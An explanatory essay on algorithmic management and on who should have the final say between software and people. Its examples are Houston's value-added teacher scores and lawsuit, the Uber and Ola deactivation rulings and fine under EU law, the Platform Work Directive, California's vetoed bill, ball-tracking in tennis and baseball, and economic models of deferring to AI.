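Hiring managers and judges use predictions to decide about other people, but in Houston's public schools and at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, software assessed the workers themselves. They could lose their jobs over a bad result. This is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers. A teacher has no right to override her own rating and can only contest it, which requires knowing how the software produced it.

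### How Houston scored its teachers

Between 2010 and 2015, many American states passed laws requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures such as test scores, according to Education Week (2017). In the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district started using a value-added model, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which it licensed from the software company SAS. Such a model measures how much pupils' test scores grow, because the level of the scores depends heavily on what the pupils knew before they met the teacher.

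The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the calculation. EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The district then divided the result by its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved it:

Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

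| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose two teachers' pupils both grow 3 points less than the state average. The first teacher has few pupils and a standard error of 2, so her index is −1.5 and her rating is "below". The second has more pupils and a standard error of 1.2, which gives her an index of −2.5 and a rating of "well below". The estimated shortfall is the same, but the evidence for it is stronger in the second case, so a very low rating doesn't necessarily mean very bad teaching.

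Chance also puts some average teachers in the bottom categories. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will get an index below −2 in a given year, and another 136 will get one between −2 and −1.

### From a low score to a dismissal

Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. The rest covered classroom teaching and professional conduct, so in principle a supervisor's high ratings could outweigh a poor score.

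Other policies made that harder. In 2012 the district added low value-added results to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers whose value-added scores it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals on whether the district met the goal. The district always fell far short, with about 20% of these teachers leaving in the first year and 25% in the third. But a principal who wanted to keep a low-scoring teacher now risked a worse evaluation herself, much like the naviHealth coordinators whose managers told them to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length.

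The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom teaching with the EVAAS scores. The district denied this, and the court did not resolve the dispute. If the allegation was true, the EVAAS score could have determined up to 80% of a teacher's appraisal in 2014–15, because the classroom teaching rating counted for 50% in addition to the score's official weight.

The district said it never dismissed anyone solely because of a low score, but the court found evidence to the contrary. For example, four teachers received letters saying that the school board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them for lack of pupil progress, as shown by value-added scores. The union identified twelve members who it said had lost their contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to another post without termination proceedings, so no hearing officer examined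 their scores.

### Why teachers could not check their scores

SAS treated its source code and methods as trade secrets and did not share them, even with the district. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to. It gave each teacher a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to her, and the share of their instruction she was responsible for. That might help her spot a pupil she had never taught, but she could not use it to recalculate her score. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

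Even if a teacher found a mistake, it would not have been corrected promptly. The district explained in its FAQ that changing one teacher's information would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher would also have needed everyone else's data to verify her own score, because each score depended on comparisons with other pupils.

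### What the federal court decided

The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued the district in 2014. Teachers' unions brought more than a dozen such cases around that time. The district asked Smith to reject all the claims without a trial. On 4 May 2017 he rejected most of them but allowed one to proceed.

The surviving claim was about procedural due process. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without a fair procedure, and a public school teacher's contract counts as property. Before a district dismisses her, it must explain why in enough detail for her to show any error.

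Smith relied on a 1982 appeal involving two air traffic controllers whom the FAA had dismissed after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine. The samples had since been destroyed. The appeals court ruled that the controllers should have had a chance to test the samples themselves, and that questioning the laboratory's director was not enough. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is an established technique while experts still disputed value-added scoring.

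The district replied that the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith wrote that, given the district's policies, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score, which implies that the officer's authority to keep a teacher was only formal.

Smith did not want to force SAS to publish its secrets. His remedy was to overturn a public employer's policy of basing dismissals on a formula nobody can check, and to leave the formula secret. Vendors must then choose between opening their methods to scrutiny and losing customers who need to use the scores for dismissals.

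The other claims failed, mostly because the legal standard was lenient. The teachers argued that the scores were too biased and erratic to be rationally connected to good teaching. But a policy passes this test if a reasonable official could believe it helps even a little, and Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools". He cited a Tennessee case in which the judge reasoned that civil trials need only 51% certainty, so a 68% confidence level must be good enough for a teacher's rating. The comparison is shaky because a confidence level describes how often a method's margin of error would contain the right answer over many uses, and the chance that a particular rating is correct can be lower.

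Smith also rejected the claim that the rules were unconstitutionally vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score, even if they could not verify the score. He rejected the claim that aligning supervisors' ratings was unequal treatment because he did not think the practice sorted teachers into groups.

The two sides settled in October 2017, so the due process claim never went to trial. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher as long as she cannot independently test or challenge her score, according to the union's press release, reposted by Ravitch (2017). The district also paid $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement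 ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Do value-added scores identify bad teachers?

Smith's due process ruling concerned only whether SAS calculated scores correctly from the right data. He treated whether a correct score measures how well someone teaches as a separate question, and on that question the evidence for value-added scores is better than the Houston case might suggest.

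*Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) lists the economists Thomas Kane and John Friedman among the district's expert witnesses. Friedman, Raj Chetty and Jonah Rockoff had linked the school records of more than a million children to tax data. Pupils whose teachers had high value-added scores were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults. The three economists estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25.

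Kane's Measures of Effective Teaching project randomly assigned classes to teachers within schools to test whether teachers with high scores simply get pupils who would have improved anyway. Teachers whom earlier measures, including value-added scores, had rated more effective did raise achievement more on average. Even Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the Houston teachers, agreed there was pretty good evidence that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results.

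Even when a correlation holds across thousands of teachers, many individual teachers can get the wrong rating. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 teachers are exactly average and 100 are bad, with a true index of −2. Chance will push the measured index below −2 for half of the bad teachers and about 21 of the average ones.

| | Bad teachers | Average teachers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "well below" | 50 | 21 | 71 |
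| Any other rating | 50 | 879 | 929 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A district that replaced all 71 teachers would probably improve its teaching, since 70% of them are bad at the job. But it would also dismiss 21 people who are as good as most of their colleagues. Both the economists and the teachers' union could cite this table to support their position.

Access to the code would not help those 21 teachers, because SAS calculated their scores correctly and a recalculation would produce the same result. Separate evidence might help them, such as another year's results or the opinion of someone who has watched them teach. Supervisors could not provide that evidence if they had to adjust their opinions to match the score.

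A recalculation would also repeat any systematic bias. The Houston teachers argued that the model put those who taught English-language learners or high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores. A class already near the top of the test has little room to improve, and its teacher would know this even if the model did not allow for it.

### How Uber and Ola blocked drivers

Uber and Ola drivers in London, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), took their disputes to court in Amsterdam. Some had lost access to Uber's app after the company accused them of fraud. Uber said its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, internal protocols required these employees to consider other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud.

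A lower court had accepted that people made these decisions, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated them as fully automated. According to Fountain Court Chambers, it described the reviews as not "much more than a purely symbolic act". One reason was that it lacked evidence that the reviews could change the outcome. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to deactivate the account permanently.

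Talking to the driver matters because she may know something that isn't in the trip record. Suppose the software flags her for taking a long route to inflate the fare. The record will show that the route was long, but she may be the only one who knows that the police had closed the bridge. A reviewer who sees only the record will probably reach the same conclusion as the software.

Most of the drivers flagged can also be honest, even when the software is fairly accurate. If 100 of 10,000 drivers cheat, and the software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest drivers, it flags 288 people, of whom 198 are honest. If reviewers approved every flag, all 198 would lose their work.

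The drivers wanted to know how the companies' systems matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on the three rulings, explains that the court granted most of their requests but refused one driver's. Uber and Ola had to disclose which factors the systems considered and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Both companies argued that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that they could withhold some details to protect those secrets, but not everything.

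This is less than the Houston court thought a teacher needed. A driver who learns that detours count heavily towards a fraud score can explain the closed bridge, but she cannot recalculate the score. The right to an explanation may be more useful to her than the right to recalculate, since her best defence is a fact about the trip. A teacher has no equivalent fact to offer when her score depends on thousands of other pupils.

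Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for not giving two drivers the required information, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

The rulings rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, for example where the person has given explicit consent, but the company must then provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision.

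Under European regulators' guidelines, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless human involvement is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewer needs real as well as formal authority.

The Amsterdam court also ruled that the right to an explanation applies only to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

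The narrow reading gives companies an awkward incentive to add a person who reviews cases properly but nearly always agrees with the software, because they may then no longer owe workers an explanation of how the software works. The EU's Court of Justice has since made that duty harder to avoid. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

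### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority concluded that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and had blocked others, sometimes permanently, because of low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which received the complaints, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026).

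Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. It equals about €6.5 million for each of those 126 drivers, but that count covers only one year and excludes drivers blocked on suspicion of fraud.

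The regulators' published summaries do not show how many of the blocked drivers had done nothing wrong. Article 22 protects honest and dishonest drivers alike from fully automated decisions. The best available figure on errors comes from a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared.

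That result is more informative than the success rate of appeals against insurers' denials, because it covers everyone who reported a deactivation, including those who never appealed. But it relies on workers' own accounts, and a survey of people doing platform work may miss those who were permanently blocked and no longer do it.

The threat of deactivation also affects drivers who never lose their accounts. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. A driver may judge the danger better than the app does, but she stops acting on her judgment if the app will penalise her for it.

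### The Platform Work Directive

In October 2024, the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. About 43 million people in the EU work this way. The directive's best-known provision presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls her work, unless the company proves otherwise.

The directive's rules on algorithms go further than Article 22, and they protect self-employed workers too. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. Workers have a right to an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system makes or supports, so a company cannot avoid explaining itself by adding a human reviewer. A worker can ask the platform to review the decision and must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must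 correct it or compensate her.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, to give them the training and authority to override automated decisions, and not to punish them for doing so. The nurses and insurance coordinators in earlier cases had no such protection. A platform could still discourage overrides indirectly, for instance by giving each reviewer too many cases to investigate.

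If a passenger reports at two in the morning that her driver is drunk, software could block him at once, but the directive requires a person for every suspension, so the platform needs someone on duty to do it. Because a wrongful suspension costs an honest driver a few hours' income and a missed warning could lead to a death, the reviewer should act on fairly weak evidence and investigate afterwards.

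The directive may also help when a system measures the wrong thing. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The software may have recorded the absences correctly, but it ignored the reasons for them. Platforms must now consult workers' representatives before changing such systems, which could expose this kind of problem before riders lose shifts.

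The directive takes full effect only once each country writes it into national law, and the deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to an EUobserver count reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote just before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

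Countries that miss the deadline risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive protecting whistleblowers. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Until the late governments act, drivers in their countries can still rely on Article 22, which applies directly in every member state, and on any protection in national law. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

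### California's vetoed bill

The Houston ruling does not help an American Uber driver, because constitutional due process binds public employers, not private companies. Her protection would have to come from legislation or a contract. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a person to review its output and other relevant information. Employers would also have had to notify workers in writing about the systems they used.

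Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They argued that it defined automated systems so broadly that it would cover everyday software such as scheduling tools, and that the notices would be expensive, particularly for small firms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He objected that the notice requirements would apply to even the most innocuous tools and that the restrictions were too broad.

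These objections are strongest against the notices. A café that used software to plan its shifts would have had extra paperwork even if it never used the software in decisions to dismiss anyone. The objections are weaker against the rule on dismissals, which would have applied far less often and required what Uber says it already does for permanent deactivations. In 2026 McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, also aimed at automated discipline and dismissal.

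The most useful part of SB 7 was probably its requirement to check other information. An employer could satisfy a ban on "solely" automated dismissals by having a manager approve each one, as Uber's risk team did. A manager who also has to find out why the driver took the long route, or watch the teacher's class, might notice that the software is wrong.

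## Line judges, umpires and the right to challenge a call

Tennis and baseball players have appealed officials' calls to a ball-tracking system whose ruling is final, whereas Uber's drivers had to appeal software's decisions to a person. Sport is the clearest test of who should decide, because cameras record where every ball went. Researchers can therefore count the mistakes that nobody challenged, which they could not do for insurers' unappealed denials.

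### How cameras locate a ball

Tennis and baseball both use a system called Hawk-Eye. A single camera image shows the ball's direction but not its distance. A second camera, placed elsewhere, gives another direction, and the ball is where the two lines cross. Software repeats this calculation frame by frame and joins the positions into a path, which shows where the ball bounced or crossed a boundary. Extra cameras reduce the error and help when a player blocks the view. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) describes six to ten cameras around a tennis court, and *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve at a baseball ground.

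Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 mm in tennis, where the ball is 67 mm wide. For baseball, Wang and colleagues cite league officials, who put the median error at 0.17 inches (about 4 mm) and are 99% confident that the error is below 0.48 inches.

Defector's *What is a strike* points out that the system still rules on pitches within its margin of error. ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) reports that Seattle's catcher, Cal Raleigh, won a challenge by 0.2 inches. That is barely more than the system's median error, so the umpire may have been right. But an error is as likely to help one team as the other, and someone has to settle the call.

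### Tennis with challenges

From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call. They had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the official was right. Almog and colleagues studied 698 men's singles matches from around that time. In 109 of them, Hawk-Eye recorded the ball but players could not yet challenge, so the researchers could measure officials' mistakes with and without challenges.

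Once players could challenge calls, officials called more of the balls closest to the line "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. Reversing a wrong "in" call during a rally normally settles the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so after reversing it the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials also shifted away from whichever kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed in the same match, especially after a wrong "out" call.

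Almog and colleagues found no general sign that officials became careless when a machine could correct their mistakes. When players could challenge calls, officials' error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. But on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

The study's raw figures for balls within 100 mm of the line show how many mistakes survived.

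| Per 1,000 close calls | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without challenges | 56 | 83 | 139 |
| Officials' mistakes with challenges | 62 | 63 | 125 |
| Mistakes corrected by a challenge | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| Mistakes that stood | 41 | 49 | 90 |

The right to challenge a call was associated with about a third fewer uncorrected mistakes. Even so, 72% of officials' mistakes stood, although the machine could have corrected nearly all of them. Players rarely ran out of challenges, so the limit on challenges does not explain most of the uncorrected mistakes. Players may have missed the mistakes or been too unsure to risk a challenge.

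Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other differences between them might explain part of the change. Among only the events observed both with and without challenges, the shift towards "in" calls was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Wimbledon without line judges

A machine that makes every line call does not depend on players to spot mistakes. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling, ending a tradition of nearly 150 years, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025). The system used more than 450 cameras across 18 courts (RNZ, 2025). A chair umpire still ran each match, but players could no longer challenge a call. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that Wimbledon did not use video replays either.

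On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead in the first set against Britain's Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball clearly long, but no "out" call came. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play and telephoned to check the system. He announced that it had not tracked the point and ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and the game. "You took the game away from me," Pavlyuchenkova told him. She went on to win the match.

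The operators had switched off tracking on part of the court by mistake. It stayed off for a game, during which the system missed three "out" calls. Helwerth made two of them himself, without knowing that tracking was off. He could also have made the third, because under the rules the chair umpire made the call if the system failed to, and replayed the point only if he could not tell where the ball had landed. Pavlyuchenkova said he admitted afterwards that he had seen that the ball was out. If so, he had the formal authority and the information to decide correctly, but still waited for the machine.

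The system's silence normally means that the ball was in. With tracking off, the system would be silent wherever the ball landed, but nobody had told Helwerth it was off. Similarly, students in the flight simulator study missed problems that their automated aid failed to announce.

The tournament apologised to both players and removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking manually, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025). Removing that control prevents the same mistake, but a camera could still fail or the software could lose the ball. An automatic warning to the umpire whenever part of the court is untracked would help with those failures too. RNZ reported another error within days.

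### Baseball's challenge system

In baseball, the umpire behind home plate judges every pitch that the batter does not swing at. If the pitch passes through the strike zone, an imaginary area above the plate, it is a strike, and otherwise it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced its Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) for the 2026 season. The umpire still makes every call, but the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge it immediately. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, managers, coaches and other players may not take part. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left gets one for each extra inning. The system's ruling on a challenge is binding, but the umpire's call stands unless a player challenges it.

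Players challenged 10,557 calls in the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the system reversed 5,686 of them, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers succeeded in 59% of their challenges, batters in 49% and pitchers, who seldom challenged, in 40%. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), an article on the league's website, says one reason for a similar gap in the minor leagues is that catchers can take a longer view of the game than batters, who get only brief turns at the plate. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that batters did better with their challenges in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that teams challenged more often. Batters may have been learning, although playoff teams also have better players.

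These success rates show that players choose their challenges fairly well. Wang and colleagues cite figures from the website Umpire Scorecards that put individual umpires' accuracy between 91% and 96% in 2025, so a player who challenged calls at random would win perhaps one time in ten.

The challenge system also seems to have changed calls that nobody challenges. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that when the most common kind of fastball passed just outside the zone, umpires called it a strike 25% of the time in 2026, compared with an average of 42% from 2015 to 2025. Umpires had already been getting more accurate, but this drop went beyond the earlier trend. The league also redefined the zone in 2026, so the threat of a challenge may not be the only cause. After a call was overturned, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the zone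 they had misjudged, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the adjustment in the next game.

### Why MLB kept the umpires

MLB also tested full automation, in which the machine judged every pitch and sent the call to the umpire through an earpiece. South Korea's league has automated all its ball and strike calls since 2024. But few people in American baseball wanted full automation, according to a 2024 MLB survey that Wang and colleagues obtained.

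| Preferred arrangement | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire with challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Umpire alone | 38% | 30% |
| Full automation | 8% | 23% |

One concern was framing, a catcher's skill of subtly moving his glove to make a borderline pitch look like a strike. Framing is useless when a machine judges every pitch. Under a challenge system, it still works unless an opponent notices, and deciding when to challenge also becomes a skill.

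Umpires' views are less clear. League executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation, because they would no longer face scrutiny for every call. A challenge system leaves umpires responsible for each decision and then shows their mistakes to the whole stadium, so keeping the first decision may be worth less to them than one might expect.

The league also had to decide what the machine should measure, which took seven years of testing. The rulebook's strike zone is a three-dimensional box whose height depends on the batter's stance. ABS uses a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and stretching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The designers made it flat partly because a curveball can clip the front of the box on its way down. That pitch is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires rarely call it one, and players found it strange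 when the machine did. The machine therefore outperforms umpires at applying a zone that the league based partly on umpires' habits.

### When a challenge is worth the risk

A team that fails a challenge loses a chance to correct a later mistake. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Challenge or Pass?* how sure a player should be before taking that risk. The player should challenge when p > C / (C + B), which has the same form as the rule for overriding a system. p is the chance that the challenge succeeds, B is the number of runs a reversal would be worth, and C is the number of runs the team can expect to lose later by having one fewer challenge.

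In one game, Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took an inning-ending third strike with two teammates on base and did not challenge the call. A reversal would have been worth 0.782 runs, and a failed challenge would have lost his team 0.090, so he needed only a 10% chance of success to justify a challenge (0.090 / (0.782 + 0.090)). The pitch was about 2.4 inches outside the zone, and the researchers estimate that a batter with an accurate impression of it would have had a 39% chance.

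Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds challenged the call on the first pitch of his at-bat, with nobody on base, and won. But the reversal was worth only 0.032 runs, and a failed challenge would have lost his team 0.085, so he should have challenged only if he was at least 73% sure the call was wrong.

The threshold also depends on how many challenges are left. For a reversal worth 0.10 runs in the first inning, a home batter needs a 47% chance of success if his team has two challenges and 61% if it has one. The threshold falls later in the game, when fewer calls remain to save a challenge for.

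Players save their last challenge less than this rule suggests. Lee and colleagues found that teams with one challenge left used it about as readily as teams with two, except when a reversal looked likely. Players were still cautious overall. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged only 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Some may have been saving a challenge, but others may not have noticed the mistake.

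Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested their rule on 983 games from the second half of the season. With it, teams would have made 6.14 challenges per game instead of 4.59. The success rate would have dropped from 55% to 44%, but the value of the corrected calls would have risen by 18.5%, from 0.452 to 0.536 runs per game. A player who knew exactly where every pitch went could have recovered 1.347 runs per game. These are modelled values, because a reversed call would also change the pitches that follow.

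A high success rate in challenges is a poor target for a team. William Contreras of Milwaukee won only 57% of his 185 challenges, but he saved more runs with them than any other catcher, including Philadelphia's J. T. Realmuto, who won 81% of his.

### What does not carry over to other jobs

A baseball challenge takes 15 to 20 seconds, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* (2026), and everyone accepts the answer. Few jobs have a similar way to check a decision. Doctors may need weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a court never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

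Limiting challenges is fair only if the reviewer is almost always right, so that people with valid complaints keep their challenges. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of valid complaints. A worker who starts with two challenges and makes only valid complaints would lose both after an average of six or seven complaints, and could then make no more.

A team can also save its challenges for important calls, because it faces dozens of calls in every game and most are minor, whereas a driver who has just lost her account has no more important decision to save her appeal for. A limit on appeals would do the most harm to the people who receive the most wrong decisions.

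A line call depends on where the ball landed, so an official has almost no information beyond the system's that could justify a different call. By contrast, the nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient had noticed a catheter that the alert may not have accounted for. If his hospital had used the same software to review his objection, the software could have repeated the original mistake.

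## What the cases show about when experts should defer

The table compares the eight cases. The private information column lists information the expert may have that the system lacks, whether or not it leads to better decisions.

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence that the system is better | Expert's private information | Does the truth come out later? | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
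| Pilots and collision alarms | Seconds | Good data and design, few counts of overrides | Little, and often misleading | Usually | The system, with narrow exceptions |
| Air traffic planning | Minutes to hours | Weak | Tired staff, pilots' reports | Partly | Local managers; unclear for controllers |
| Nurses and sepsis alerts | Minutes | Mixed | Signs at the bedside | Usually | Often a doctor |
| Doctors and diagnostic AI | Minutes to days | Strong on images and written cases, weak on patients' health | History and examination | Often, after weeks | The doctor, outside a few pilots |
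| Insurers' care staff | Days | None published | The patient's condition | Rarely | Formally, the insurer's doctor |
| Hiring managers and bail judges | Minutes to days | Strong in most studies | Interviews and hearings | Only for people hired or released | The manager or judge |
| Teachers and drivers | Moments to months | Good on average for teachers, unknown for drivers | Events in the class or on the trip | Rarely | The employer or platform |
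| Sports officials | Seconds | Very strong | Almost none | Within seconds | The system, once it rules |

The case for experts deferring is clearest with collision alarms and ball tracking, because decisions take seconds and the expert seldom has useful information that the system lacks.

Elsewhere, evidence about who performs better does not determine who has authority, so current practice is a poor guide to who should decide. Software has outperformed most radiologists on the same X-rays, yet doctors keep nearly all their authority. NaviHealth had published no comparison with clinicians when, according to journalists, it told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of its predictions. Doctors can defend their authority through licences and professional bodies, while NaviHealth's care coordinators answered to managers who had a target to meet.

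An organisation can correct a bad arrangement more easily if it later learns whether its decisions were right. An insurer that stops paying for care seldom learns how the patient would have done with another week of it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they do not experiment enough.

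### Why a less accurate AI can be the better choice

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to an employer who must give the last word to either a worker or an AI. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability E. The worker finds the options with probability e, which rises with her effort. She then picks her own favourite, which is worth a fraction α of the best option to the employer. Whoever has the last word but has found nothing accepts the other's recommendation. If the best option is worth 1, the employer can expect

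AI has the last word: E + (1 − E) × e × α

Worker has the last word: e × α + (1 − e) × E

A higher E makes the worker try less hard, because her work matters less often. In one version of the model that the economists solve, her effort, e, falls to 1 − E when the AI makes the final decision. The table shows the results when α is 0.9, meaning that the worker and employer want nearly the same things.

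| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Chance that the worker finds the options | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.72 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.95 |

An employer choosing between an AI system with a 20% chance of finding the best option and one with a 40% chance should choose the 20% system. Using no AI would be better than using either, and this holds until the AI's chance passes about 89%.

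Giving the worker the last word makes her try harder, because she gets her way more often. In the 40% row, this benefits the employer only if it raises her chance of finding the options by more than 8%. If her favourite were worth only 0.6 to the employer, that chance would have to rise by more than 80%. The case for letting experts decide is therefore much stronger when they want what the employer wants.

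The model allows for an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the worker dislikes so much that she works to avoid them. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey describes managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased AI might prompt them to read every application so that they can argue for their favourites. But the extra effort would serve the bias that the employer wants to remove, and letting the AI overrule the managers would leave them with little reason to make an effort.

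Paying people to stay alert gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a careful reviewer catches half of an AI's mistakes. If the AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, she catches 50, but if it makes 10, she catches only 5. A bonus for each catch would then have to be ten times as large to reward the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a more general result by Bastani and Cachon that, under some payment schemes, the cost of maintaining effort rises rapidly with the AI's accuracy.

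The best-known experiment on this loss of effort is Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's, in which 181 recruiters each judged 44 job applications. Some recruiters had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75% of the time, and some had none. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, and many readers took the results as a warning against very good AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. By his reading, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation, so Collins argues that they deferred to it too little.

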